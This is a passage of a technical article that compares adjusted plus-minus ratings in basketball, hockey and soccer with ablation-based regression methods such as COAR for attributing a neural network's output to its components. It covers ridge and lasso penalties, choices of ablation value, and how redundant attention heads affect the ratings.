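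Sill's baseline forecast ignores the players and always predicts that the home team will win by 3.61 points, the average home margin. He tuned two other settings by cross-validation: the number of minutes below which players share one rating, and how much less weight to give earlier seasons.

| Model | RMSE in points | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Same home margin for every game | 12.58 | 0 |
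| Least squares, one season | 12.76 | Below 0 |
| Least squares, three seasons | 12.01 | 8.8% |
| Ridge, one season | 11.54 | 15.9% |
| Ridge, three seasons | 11.47 | 16.9% |

With one season of data, ordinary APM predicted worse than the forecast that left out the players. Adding two more seasons helped least squares a good deal but ridge regression very little, and ridge regression with one season of data predicted better than least squares with three. Ridge regression nearly doubled the variance explained, from 8.8% to 16.9%, which Sill described as nearly doubling the accuracy of APM. The typical error fell by only about half a point, because most of the variation in a single game's result has nothing to do with which players were on the court.

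Zhou and Guan (2026), in *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics*, add that nobody could have made these predictions before the games. The predictions used the lineups that actually played and the number of possessions each one had. This makes the test a fair way to compare ratings, but it overstates how well they would predict future results.

Analysts had mostly blamed APM's odd results on collinearity, which arises when some players appear together so often that their individual effects are hard to separate. Sill thought this was only part of the explanation and that the more general problem was overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns that don't recur in new data. He compared it to a new player who makes 67% of his shots in the first five games. That figure fits the available data best but is a poor forecast for the season.

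Together, his values of λ and the prior standard deviations imply that chance moves the margin by about 1.5 points for each pair of possessions, one per team. A player with a rating of +3 moves it by 0.03 points, or a fiftieth as much. Least squares has to estimate several hundred effects of about this size from one season, which leaves much room for chance errors, and it does not discount large estimates.

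Statistical theory supports Sill on forecasting. If later games had the same mix of lineups, the extra squared error from estimating the ratings would depend on the number of ratings and the amount of data, not on how much the players' appearances overlapped. When two players share most of their minutes, an overestimate of one tends to go with an underestimate of the other. These errors largely cancel whenever both play, but they remain in the individual ratings. Jacobs and *Modeling Player and Team Performance in Basketball* (Terner and Franks, 2020) both treat collinearity as the central difficulty, which seems right for dividing credit between teammates. Sill's experiment cannot separate the two problems, because the ridge penalty reduces both.

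### RAPM in recent work

Sill tested only the end of a single season. In *Dummy RAPM*, Watts, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026) ran a similar test on 16 seasons between 2007 and 2025, with 19,589 games and nearly 500,000 stints. They fitted the ratings on each season's games up to the end of February and tested them on March and April. Their standard version of RAPM explained an average of 17.3% of the variance in game margins, close to Sill's figure. His result evidently holds beyond 2009, and fifteen more years of data have not made the basic method much more accurate.

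Some analysts drop players with few minutes from the regression but keep their stints, so a lineup with one such player looks as if it had only four members. Watts and colleagues instead recorded how many dropped players each side had on the court. The average RMSE fell from 12.897 to 12.856, with an improvement in 13 of the 16 seasons. The gain over giving every player a rating was only 0.026 points, which could be chance. Sill had likewise found that a minutes cutoff mattered little once he used ridge regression.

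Many current versions give each player two ratings, one for offence and one for defence. The outcome is then the number of points the attacking team scores, and each stint or possession involves five offensive and five defensive ratings. *Lineup Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus (L-RAPM)* (Petridis and Pelechrinis, 2026) uses player ratings as a starting point for rating whole lineups, and also allows different penalties for offence and defence. For the 2022–23 season, penalties of 4,000 for offence and 6,000 for defence predicted best. If chance variation is the same for both, this corresponds to a prior in which players differ about 18% less in defence than in offence. Other current ratings pull each player towards a value based on box-score statistics instead of towards zero.

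### What a rating leaves out

Terner and Franks contrast RAPM with a measure based on tracking data, which values what a player does with the ball moment by moment. That measure shows which decisions helped, but its original version gives no credit for screens, for runs that draw defenders away, or for defence. RAPM includes all of these, but it cannot show which of them a player is good at. Rating offence and defence separately helps a little. Jacobs gives the shot-blocker Manute Bol −2.53 in offence and +2.83 in defence, which add up to an unremarkable +0.30. But the defensive rating still does not distinguish between shots he blocked and shots that opponents decided not to take.

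The rating also depends on the penalty. When Sill compared ratings with and without it on the same season, Steve Blake moved from the 22nd percentile of players to the 73rd, and Delonte West from the 38th to the 87th. Cauchois advises analysts to report λ along with any ratings, because one player may rank above another at one value of λ and below at another. Terner and Franks note that the ratings of players who often share the court are especially sensitive to this choice. Choosing λ by predictive accuracy is principled, but the value that best predicts games may not divide credit most fairly between two teammates.

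The assumption that players' effects add is harder to defend, because a player's contribution depends on the rest of the team. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shooting for Fit*, point out that five players share one ball. Two players who like to shoot from the same places get in each other's way, while a good long-range shooter makes room for teammates near the basket.

*Measuring individual worker output in a complementary team setting* (Ghimire, Ehrlich and Sanders, 2020) tested whether a player's rating is independent of his teammates. It used Real Plus-Minus, a RAPM-type rating published by the broadcaster ESPN, from the 2013–14 to 2018–19 seasons. If the regression fully removed teammates' influence, a player's rating should stay the same when his teammates get better. Comparing each player with himself in other seasons, the paper found that his rating rose by 0.17 points for every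 one-point rise in his teammates' average rating. A second method, which predicted the quality of a player's current teammates from their ratings a year earlier, gave a rise of 0.66 points.

They concluded that good teammates make a player more productive in ways the rating does not separate out. That is plausible, but the penalty could produce the same pattern even if players' effects added perfectly. In the invented example they do add, and ridge regression still gave the passenger 1.81 points for playing beside the star. The figure of 0.66 may also partly reflect good players joining good teams, because the second method does not compare players with themselves. The smaller figure is easier to trust. It implies that a typical difference in teammate quality changes a rating by about 0.25 points, which is modest compared with the ratings' standard deviation of 2.57.

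Even when the average effect is small, the errors can be large for players whose value depends on a particular teammate. Suppose the screener in the example helps only when the star is there to shoot. The margin in stint 4 is then 0 instead of +4, and the other three margins stay the same. Least squares still gives the star 6, but the screener and the passenger now get 1.33 each. The passenger gains credit because the passenger was on the court the one time the screen worked. If all eight combinations of the three players had occurred equally often, a regression with a constant term would have given the passenger 0 and the screener 2. The screener's 2 is the average of the 4 points the screens add with the star and the 0 they add without.

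The early head in the two-head network resembles this screener, since it works mostly through the later head. The rating of such a player or component is an average over the lineups in the data, so it depends on how often the partner was present. In basketball, the coach decides that. If a coach always plays the screener with a shooter, the screens look valuable in the data, but the data are poor evidence of what the screener would do on another team. Zhou and Guan similarly argue that a rating used in recruitment describes what a player contributed in one setting. Using a ridge penalty is not evidence that the contribution would carry over to a new setting, because the penalty only reduces the effect of chance.

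## How is a lineup regression run on a network?

In team sports, coaches choose the lineups, but a researcher studying a network can ablate a different random set of components in every run. The researcher then regresses the network's output on the record of which components were on.

This requires four choices in advance:

- the components to rate, such as attention heads or single neurons
- the output to explain, such as the logit of the right answer
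- the ablation value that stands in for a component when it is off
- the keep rate *p*, which is the share of components that stay on in each run

The rest is mechanical.

1. Draw a random mask, with a 1 for every component to keep and a 0 for every component to ablate.
2. Run the network on the input with that mask and record the output.
3. Repeat with new masks, usually thousands of times.
4. Fit the regression output = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ + error, where *x*₁ is the first component's entry in the mask and *b*₁ is its rating.

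### COAR and head attribution

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, named their version COAR, short for component attribution via regression. They tested it mainly on image classifiers, including a ResNet-18 that sorts small pictures into ten classes. Its components are 2,306 convolution filters, small grids of weights that the network slides across the picture to detect a pattern. They ablated a filter by setting all its weights to zero. The output they measured was the margin, the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any wrong class, which is positive when the classifier is right.

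Each run ablates a random 10% of the filters. After 50,000 runs on one picture, least squares gives every filter a rating for that picture. Each picture gets its own regression, so a filter can have a high rating for a frog and a low one for a truck. The table lists the networks used.

| Network | Components | Number | Ablated in each run | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Convolution filters | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 |
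| ResNet-50 | Convolution filters | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | Rows of weight matrices | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 |
| GPT-2 | Weight vectors | 64,512 | 2.5% | 200,000 |
| Phi-2, a language model | Blocks of ten weight vectors | 55,552 | 2.5% | 100,000 |

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, adapted COAR to models that answer questions about pictures. They call their version head attribution. The model receives an image, as several hundred tokens, and a request to name the main object in one word. Kim and colleagues wanted to know which attention heads matter for carrying information from the image tokens to the text tokens.

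Kim and colleagues ablate a head by replacing the keys and values it computes for the image tokens with averages over 100 images. A token's key helps determine how much attention the token gets, and its value holds the information the head passes on. An ablated head can still move information between words, so its rating covers only what it does with the image.

Their output is the logit of the right word minus the average logit over the vocabulary, rescaled so that 0 is the result with every head ablated and 1 is the result with every head intact. For each image they make 10,000 runs, ablating 75% of the heads each time. They fit an elastic net regression on 80% of the runs and check its predictions on the rest. An elastic net adds two penalties to plain least squares, a ridge penalty and a penalty on the absolute size of the ratings. The second sets many small ratings to exactly zero.

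The two teams chose very different keep rates for different reasons. Shah and colleagues wanted the ablated network to remain similar to the original, so they checked how accuracy fell as they ablated more components. Ablating 15% of them seriously damaged the ResNets but not the vision transformer. Kim and colleagues had found that ablating any one head usually changed little, and suspected that other heads were compensating. They therefore ablated 75% of heads, so that the heads that could compensate would usually be off too. The model probably still works with so many heads off because its processing of the text stays intact.

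In a more recent version, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, rate heads for a whole task instead of a single input. For mathematics, they measure the model's accuracy on 100 word problems. They replace a head's output with zeros and fit a lasso, which has only the penalty on absolute size. The lasso suits their assumption that a few heads matter a great deal and the rest hardly at all. They also assume that the effects of those few heads roughly add up, and treat interactions between heads as noise.

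### How close is this to plus-minus?

None of these three teams describes its regression as a form of plus-minus, and literature searches found no interpretability paper that uses plus-minus by name. Recent work on plus-minus is still about sport. For example, Watts and colleagues' review of earlier research covers Rosenbaum, then ridge regression and Bayesian models of players.

Interpretability researchers reached the method by other routes. Zhang and colleagues group COAR with two earlier techniques that also fit a linear model to data on what was present. LIME includes or excludes parts of an input, such as words or patches of an image. Datamodels retrain a network on many subsets of its training data and record which examples each subset contained. Ilyas and Mądry worked on datamodels before COAR, and both methods use the same margin. Bair and colleagues started from compressed sensing,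 a branch of signal processing that recovers a few important quantities from a small number of mixed measurements.

The regressions for APM and COAR are almost identical. *Hypergraph adjusted plus-minus* (2024) writes APM with one row per lineup and one column per player, with a 1 if the player was in the lineup and a 0 otherwise. The outcome is the points the lineup scored minus the points it allowed. COAR uses masks instead of lineups and the classifier's margin instead of the point difference.

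| | Basketball | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Member | Player | Component |
| Observation | Stint | One run, or one pass through a set of problems |
| Record of who was present | Lineup | Mask |
| Outcome | Scoring margin per 100 possessions | Logit, classifier's margin or accuracy |
| What replaces an absent member | A substitute | The ablation value |
| Number present | Five on each side | A share *p* of all components |
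| Opponents | Five, whom the regression also rates | None |
| Who picks the lineup | The coach | The researcher, at random |
| Luck in the outcome | Large | None, if the ablation value is fixed |
| What a rating covers | A season or more | One input or one task |

The main difference from team sports is that the lineup is random instead of chosen by a coach. Random masks prevent the collinearity that arises when a coach keeps playing the same people together. At a keep rate of 0.5, one of any two components is kept and the other masked in half the runs, and at 0.95 this still happens in about one run in ten. Random masks are also independent of the state of play, whereas a coach may save the best lineup for close games.

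A basketball lineup can do well one night and badly the next by chance, but a network with the same input, mask and ablation values gives essentially the same output every time. The error term in the network's regression therefore consists almost entirely of interactions, which are effects of combining components that a sum of separate ratings cannot express. The ratings still contain some chance error because they depend on which masks the researcher happened to draw.

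Randomly ablating 75% of a network's heads puts it in a state that never occurred in training, whereas a basketball team always plays with five players who have practised together. Ratings from random lineups therefore describe how components perform in damaged networks, which may work differently from the intact one.

### What does a coefficient mean?

Suppose the researcher decides independently for each component whether to keep it, with probability *p*. Given enough runs, the coefficient of component *i* is

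*b*ᵢ = (average output with *i* kept) − (average output with *i* ablated)

The derivation is short. When the entries of a mask are independent, each component gets the coefficient it would have in a regression on its own, which is the covariance of its entry with the output, divided by the variance of its entry. Call the two averages in the formula *K* and *L*. The average output over all runs is *pK* + (1 − *p*)*L*, so

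covariance = *pK* − *p*[*pK* + (1 − *p*)*L*] = *p*(1 − *p*)(*K* − *L*)

The variance of a variable that is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise is *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the covariance by this variance gives *K* − *L*. This result does not depend on the components' effects being additive. If they are not, the regression predicts individual runs less well, but its coefficients still mean the same thing.

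Later components respond freely in every run, so the coefficient is a total effect, averaged over random states of the rest of the network.

The keep rate *p* determines which states of the network the regression samples most often. When *p* is close to 1, the other components are nearly always on, so a component's coefficient approaches its single-ablation effect. The coefficient approaches the effect of inserting the component alone as *p* nears 0, because the others are then nearly always off. *p* could matter a great deal for a component such as head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, which scored much higher by insertion than by removal.

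With a keep rate of 0.95, each run of a network with 22,720 filters is missing 1,136 of them, whereas single ablation removes only one. For a component with exactly one backup, though, the result is still close to single ablation, because that backup is off in only 5% of runs.

The formula needs a small correction for COAR because its masks are not independent. Every run ablates the same number of components, so the ratings need a reference point, as Rosenbaum's did.

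Suppose three components add 3, 2 and 1 to the output, and every run keeps exactly two of them. The possible outputs are 5, 4 and 3. Ratings of 3, 2 and 1 with a constant of 0 fit perfectly, but so do ratings of 1, 0 and −1 with a constant of 4. The ranking is the same either way, but a researcher cannot tell from the data whether the lowest-rated component does harm or merely helps less than the others. Kim and colleagues also ablate a fixed share of components, but they penalize large ratings, which selects one solution. A researcher can avoid the problem by varying the number of ablated components, for example by choosing independently at random whether to ablate each one.

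Bair and colleagues tried independent draws, which by chance ablated some heads much more often than others. They got more stable results by balancing the masks so that every head was ablated in about the same number of runs.

Because a coefficient is an average, it can also be small for a component that is vital under a few particular masks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) warns that naive masking can badly mislead researchers about causes, and recommends adversarial masks, which a search picks to do as much damage as possible. In one example, the model had to close an angle bracket. Ablating the parts of an early attention layer that this approach flagged cut the probability of the right answer from 0.547 to 0.015. Adversarial masks help researchers avoid overlooking components, but they do not produce a rating, because a worst case does not show how much a component usually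 contributes.

### An enabler, a writer and a backup

Consider an invented network with three components. A enables the other two, much as a screener frees a shooter. B writes the right answer if A is on. C does the same, but only if B is off. Treating each letter as 1 when the component is on and 0 when it is off,

output = A × max(B, C)

So the output is 1 if A is on together with at least one of B and C, and 0 otherwise.

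At a keep rate of 0.5, all eight masks are equally likely. The output is 1 for three of them: A with B, A with C, and all three together. A is on in four masks, and the output is 1 in three of those, for an average of 0.75. With A off the average is 0, so A's coefficient is 0.75. B is also on in four masks, with an average output of 0.5. With B off the average is 0.25, because one of the four masks, A with C, still outputs 1. B's coefficient is therefore 0.25, and by the same calculation so is C's.

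For a general keep rate *p*, the output with A on is 1 unless B and C are both off, which has probability (1 − *p*)². A's coefficient is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)², or 2*p* − *p*². With B on, the output is 1 whenever A is on, which has probability *p*. With B off, the output is 1 only when A and C are both on, which has probability *p*². B's coefficient is the difference, *p* − *p*², or *p*(1 − *p*), and C's is the same.

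| | A (enabler) | B (writer) | C (backup) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect in the intact network | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Single ablation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Regression, *p* = 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Regression, *p* = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Regression, *p* = 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The enabler gets no credit when we measure direct effects, and the writer gets none when we ablate one component at a time. The regression gives all three components some credit, although at *p* = 0.95 the credit for B and C is so small that random error could easily hide it.

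The regression also gives the backup, C, as much credit as the writer, B, even though C does nothing in the intact network. The two must get equal credit because swapping them would not change the output under any mask. Equal credit is appropriate for finding out what the network could rely on, but not for explaining how it produced this particular answer.

The example also shows that a linear model can fit well even when the components' effects are not additive. No component here produces any output on its own, so the output consists entirely of interactions, yet at *p* = 0.5 the regression explains 73% of the variance in the output. Its largest error occurs when only A is on, where it predicts 0.5 and the network gives 0. Bair and colleagues justify their additive model by its success in finding the heads that matter. That success supports the model's ranking of the heads, but it doesn't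 show that their effects are additive.

### Separating direct from indirect credit

All of A's credit in this example is indirect, since A writes nothing to the output. Its coefficient doesn't show this because the regression uses only masks and outputs, which contain no information about the route by which a component had its effect.

A researcher could recover some of that information by also recording each component's own term in every run, since a transformer's logit is a sum with one term per component. Two ways of using these terms follow from the algebra above, but no published experiment seems to have tried either.

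One way to isolate a component's indirect effect is to subtract its direct effect from its coefficient. The researcher averages the component's own term over the runs that keep it, then subtracts the term's average over the runs that ablate it, which is zero under zero ablation. The difference is the component's average direct effect under the masks, and the rest of the coefficient is its average indirect effect.

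At *p* = 0.5, B's own term is 1 in half of the runs that keep B, because A is also on in those runs, so B's average direct effect is 0.5. Subtracting this from B's coefficient of 0.25 gives an indirect effect of −0.25, which is negative because B's presence stops C from writing. C has the same coefficient as B, but the split distinguishes them, since C's direct effect is 0.25 and its indirect effect is 0. A has a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 0.75.

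The direct effects must come from the same masked runs. If the researcher used the intact network's direct effects instead (1 for B and 0 for C), C would appear to have an indirect effect of 0.25, even though C never influences another component.

The other approach regresses each component's own term on the masks, so the outcome is what one component writes, not the final logit. The basketball equivalent would be regressing the shooter's points on who else was on the court. In the example, this approach gives the following coefficients at *p* = 0.5.

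| Outcome of the regression | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What B writes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| What C writes | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| The output | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rows for B and C add up to the row for the output. A gets a credit of 0.50 for enabling B and 0.25 for enabling C. A component's coefficient in its own row is its average direct effect, and its coefficients in the other components' rows make up its indirect effect. The table therefore contains everything the subtraction gives and also shows which components benefited.

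Such a table could also help distinguish backups from opponents. Suppose another component, D, subtracted 0.7 from the output whenever B wrote. B's coefficient would be negative in D's row, as it is in C's row, but D's coefficient in its own row would be negative, while C's is positive. Heads such as 10.7 in GPT-2 would be harder to classify, because they oppose the name movers but help once the name movers are removed.

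Neither approach needs extra runs, though the number of coefficients grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which makes 20,736 coefficients if every head's term is an outcome. There are also some conditions:

- The rows add up exactly for least squares, and for ridge regression with the same penalty in every row, but not for the lasso or the elastic net.
- The output has to be a logit, or the difference between two fixed logits. COAR's margin does not qualify as it stands, because the strongest wrong class can change from run to run. Accuracy cannot be split into terms at all.
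- The rescaling before the unembedding complicates matters. If the researcher divides the terms in each run by that run's own factor, they add up to the logit, but a change in the factor then counts as an indirect effect even when no component has responded.

The table would also show only the last link in a chain. If A affected B through a middle component, A's credit would appear in B's row with no record of the middle component.

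In the closest published experiment, Ahmad and colleagues measured how later parts of a model respond as one or two core neurons vary, but they did not draw random masks over the whole network. Kim and colleagues extended the regression to image tokens. After finding the important heads, they kept only those, ablated 75% of the image tokens at random, and rated each token by its contribution to the answer.

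### The choice of ablation value

Each coefficient measures a component's contribution relative to whatever replaces it. Suppose a head adds 5 to the correct logit on every input. Zero ablation gives it a credit of 5, while mean ablation gives it none, because its average output is the same as its normal output. Mean ablation therefore measures only the part of the head's contribution that varies with the input, whereas zero ablation measures all of it.

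In many models, zero and the mean activation are nearly the same. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the loss of accuracy on grammar tests after zero and mean ablation. The correlation between the two losses was at least 0.988 in five families of language models, including Llama and Mistral, where average activations are close to zero. It was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero. Much of the research on self-repair uses GPT-2, so its ablation results may depend unusually heavily on the choice between zero and mean ablation.

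The same question arises for COAR, which zeroes weights instead of activations. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) replaced the same sets of weights in a small Gemma model with either zero or the average of the whole weight matrix. The damage was almost identical, because the average was tiny compared with the weights it replaced. When row or column averages were used instead, the conditions ranked similarly by damage, but the model's text varied more.

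Two replacement values can give similar results even when both add damage of their own. Li and Janson compared several values on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, measuring how far the ablated model's predictions moved from the intact model's. For the median head or MLP layer, the best constant did 33% as much damage as the mean, 18% as much as a resampled output and 11% as much as zero. They argue that the rest of the damage is spoofing, in which the replacement value gives the model wrong information. If so, spoofing accounted for at least two thirds of the typical component's measured importance under the usual methods.

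The ranking of components also changed. Li and Janson compared rankings against those from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a matching sentence with different names. They consider it the best older method when matching sentences exist. The best constant had a rank correlation of 0.91 with this reference, compared with about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

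These figures come from ablating one component at a time, but in a lineup regression, spoofing can also distort the ratings of other components. Suppose the value that replaces B in the example with A, B and C carries wrong information that lowers the output by 0.2 whenever A is on. Under single ablation, only B's score changes, from 0 to 0.2. In the regression at *p* = 0.5, B's coefficient rises from 0.25 to 0.35 and A's falls from 0.75 to 0.65. A loses credit because the wrong information lowers the output only when A is on.

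Replacing many components at once creates further problems. If a researcher resamples 100 heads from 100 different inputs, later components receive contradictory information. If all 100 outputs come from the same other input, the information is consistent, but the model may respond to that input instead of the original. Replacing each output with a constant avoids both problems, but the best constant for a component in an otherwise intact network may not be the best when most of the network is off. Anyone using optimal ablation in a lineup regression should probably choose the constants under the same random masks that the regression uses.

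Shah and colleagues tested their choice of zeroing by halving the filters' activations in ResNet-18 instead. The resulting ratings were similar and predicted the effects of zeroing well. This is somewhat reassuring, but halving moves an activation in the same direction as zeroing, only half as far. Replacing activations with their mean or with resampled values would have been a harder test.

Other recent ablation studies have compared replacement values. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats an analysis of a 32-billion-parameter model with counterfactual, mean and zero ablation. A lineup regression needs a complete new set of runs for each replacement value, because every recorded output depends on what replaced the ablated components.

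## What happens when components are redundant?

When two attention heads can each do the other's work, it is hard to divide credit between them. Switching off either head alone changes almost nothing, because the other takes over. This functional redundancy is different from collinearity. Two hockey players who share every minute on the ice are collinear, because the data contain no minute with just one of them playing, so a regression cannot separate their effects. More varied lineups would separate the players, but random masks already vary the heads independently, and it is still hard to divide credit between them.

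### Players who are rarely apart

Hockey coaches send out players in lines, groups of two or three who come on and go off together. In *Estimating Player Contribution in Hockey with Regularized Logistic Regression*, Gramacy, Jensen and Taddy (2024) analysed who was on the ice for 18,154 goals over four seasons of the NHL, the main North American hockey league. The 1,467 players make more than a million possible pairs, but only about 27,000 were ever on the ice for the same goal. When they used an ordinary regression, with no regularization penalty, to predict which team scored from the players present, it ran for half an hour and produced several numerical errors.

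Macdonald (2012), in *Adjusted Plus-Minus for NHL Players using Ridge Regression*, gives the example of Henrik and Daniel Sedin, twins who were almost always on the ice together for the Vancouver Canucks. Least squares ratings for such players have large errors, and if two players were never apart, their ratings would not be unique. Macdonald used ridge regression instead. He also fitted versions of the model that count shots, which are about ten times as common as goals. The standard error of Daniel's rating for even-strength offence was 0.08 goals per hour using shots and 0.18 using goals. Counting shots reduces the role of luck, which makes the twins' few minutes apart more informative. It could not help with players who are never apart, because there would still be no lineups with one player and not the other.

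*Hypergraph adjusted plus-minus* uses a small example to show how much can depend on a few minutes of play. A team of five plays a ten-minute game with three players on the court at a time.

| Lineup | Minutes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | +3 |
| A, B, D | 3 | +2 |
| C, D, E | 2 | −1 |
| B, D, E | 1 | −2 |
| A, B, E | 1 | 0 |

A never plays without B, and B plays only one minute without A. Least squares gives A a rating of 2 and B a rating of 0. The other four lineups determine that the two ratings add up to 2, but the split depends entirely on the minute B played with D and E. If that lineup had lost by one point instead of two, A and B would each have got 1. If it had drawn, A would have got 0 and B 2. Ridge regression gives A 1.64 and B 0.35, which leaves the sum almost unchanged and narrows the gap.

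### Identical columns

When two players always play together, their columns in the data are identical, so the predictions depend only on the sum of their ratings. Suppose a soccer team's margin is 0.8 goals per match better when two such central defenders play. The table compares three ways of dividing the 0.8 between them.

| Ratings of the two defenders | Prediction error | Ridge penalty (sum of squares) | Lasso penalty (sum of absolute values) |
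|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0 | Same | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | Same | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| 3.0 and −2.2 | Same | 13.84 | 5.2 |

Least squares cannot choose among these rows or countless others. The ridge penalty is smallest for an equal split. The lasso penalty rules out the third row but is the same for the first two, so the lasso has no unique answer either. In practice it tends to give one player all the credit and the other none. An elastic net splits the credit equally because it includes a ridge penalty.

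Kharrat, López Peña and McHale (2017), in *Plus-Minus Player Ratings for Soccer*, note that when *k* players have identical columns, ridge regression gives each of them 1/*k* of the rating that one would get alone. Each player actually gets slightly more than 1/*k*, because *k* small ratings are penalized less than one large rating with the same total, so the total shrinks less.

They consider this equal split an advantage. Teams in their data could make only three substitutions per match, and a pair of central defenders may play nearly every minute of a season together. They argue that it is intuitively correct to give two players the same rating if they are always on the pitch together.

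When a coach always plays two defenders together, one could be doing nearly all the work and the data would look the same. Ridge regression gives them equal ratings because its penalty pulls both ratings towards zero. If an analyst expects ratings of 1.0 and 0.4 from other statistics, and sets the penalty to pull towards those values instead, the regression will keep the difference of 0.6 whatever the results of the matches. An equal split is a sensible guess for someone who knows nothing else about the two players, but a club that wants to sign only one of them should not treat it as a measurement.

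The standard errors barely reflect this, because they leave out the systematic error that the penalty introduces. In Macdonald's ridge results, the standard error for Daniel Sedin's goal-based rating is no larger than those of the other players in the top ten, even though he was rarely on the ice without his brother.

Gramacy and colleagues prefer the lasso because they want to find the players who stand out. The lasso sets a player's rating to exactly zero unless the evidence is strong, and most players in their results do not stand out. But when players are hard to separate, a zero may only mean that a linemate received the credit. Gramacy and colleagues also estimate the joint uncertainty in several players' ratings. This suits inseparable players better because it can show that a pair's total is well established even when it is unclear how to divide that total between them.

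### Interchangeable components

Randomly masking two attention heads produces all the lineups missing from the hockey data. Suppose the network's output is 1 if either head is on and 0 if both are off. At a keep rate of 0.5, each of the four combinations occurs in a quarter of the runs, and the best additive fit has a constant of 0.25 and a rating of 0.5 for each head.

| Heads on | Actual output | Predicted output |
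|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |
| One | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |

Every prediction is wrong by 0.25, and more runs would not reduce the error. Adding a penalty would not help either, because it only selects one set of separate ratings over another, and no such set can reproduce these outputs. The ratings leave out the interaction between the components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of ablating a set of components equals the sum of their single-ablation effects plus an interaction for every subset of two or more. Here both single effects are zero and the joint effect is 1, so the interaction accounts for the entire joint effect.

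The two ratings of 0.5 are still the correct averages for that keep rate, but they change with it. Suppose *k* components are interchangeable, so the output is 1 as long as at least one is on, and the researcher keeps each with probability *p*. With a given component kept, the output is always 1. With it ablated, the output is 1 unless all *k* − 1 others are off too, which has probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹. The coefficient is the difference between the two averages:

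coefficient = 1 − [1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹] = (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹

A component makes a difference only in the runs where all its substitutes are off.

| Share ablated in each run | No substitute | Two copies | Three copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1 | 0.025 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | Below 0.001 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | Below 0.001 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
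| 75% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

A regression that ablates few components per run is therefore nearly as likely to miss backups as single ablation, which gives every copy a score of zero. This applies to COAR, where two given filters are both off in about 250 of the 100,000 runs on ResNet-50, and three given filters in only about 12. Head attribution ablates a larger share of components per run, so two given heads are both off in about 5,600 of its 10,000 runs, and three in about 4,200.

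A drawback of heavy ablation is that it gives less credit to components that need each other. If the output is 1 only when all *k* components are on, the same reasoning gives each a coefficient of *pᵏ*⁻¹. For two such components, each gets 0.95 when the researcher ablates 5% of components, but only 0.25 at 75%. Heavy ablation can also give interchangeable components too much credit. At 75%, two copies get 0.75 each, or 1.5 in total, although together they contribute only 1.

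At a keep rate of 0.5, the regression rates each component 0.5 whether its pair is interchangeable or mutually dependent. Running it at two keep rates would distinguish these cases, because ablating a larger share of components raises the ratings of interchangeable ones and lowers those of mutually dependent ones.

Shah and colleagues fitted ratings for ResNet-50's filters at two ablation fractions, 5% and 10%, to compare their predictions. The 5% ratings predicted light ablations better, and the 10% ratings predicted heavier ones better. If the filters' effects simply added up, the two sets of ratings would differ only by chance. Interactions between filters therefore seem to matter even at these low fractions, although the test does not show how many of them come from redundancy.

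Kim and colleagues tried a wider range, ablating from 12.5% to 87.5% of heads. They judged each set of ratings by how few top-rated heads were needed to restore most of the image information, and how few to remove most of it. Ratings from runs that ablated more than half of the heads did better on both tests, and the results changed little above that level. The formula predicts this if many heads are redundant. When 12.5% of heads are ablated, a head with one substitute gets an eighth of the credit it would get without one, so a much less useful head with no substitute can outrank it.

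### Signs of redundancy in real models

The same two tests are some of the best evidence that redundancy is common. In the first, Kim and colleagues ablated all the heads, then restored them in order of rating until the output reached 80% of its intact level. In the second, they began with the intact model and ablated heads in the same order until the output fell below 20%.

Removing the output took far more heads than restoring it, and the gap was wider in larger models. If the heads' effects added up, both tests would need the same number of heads, because heads that supply 80% of the output when they are on would take away 80% when they are off. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models use redundant heads. The direction of the gap supports this explanation. If the heads depended on each other, removing the output would take fewer heads than restoring it, because ablating one would disable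 the rest, while restoring the output would require all of them.

The small effects of ablating single heads are weaker evidence of redundancy. In tests of LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the output in 80% of cases. Redundancy could explain this, but so could many heads each making a small, separate contribution.

In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues measured the interaction between the three name movers and their eight documented backups. Ablating the name movers alone lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating them together with the backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. If the effects were additive, the ratio would be 1.

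Gong and colleagues also used their ranking by growth in effect to look for backups elsewhere. In 11 of 12 tests on four kinds of head, the ranking agreed with a separate measure of which heads repaired the damage, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. They also studied induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that has appeared before, in eight other language models. Adding the heads they selected to an incomplete circuit helped more than adding random heads in all eight models, and more than adding the model's next induction heads in five. Models other than GPT-2 evidently have backups too, but this method identifies them much less reliably when nobody has mapped the circuit beforehand.

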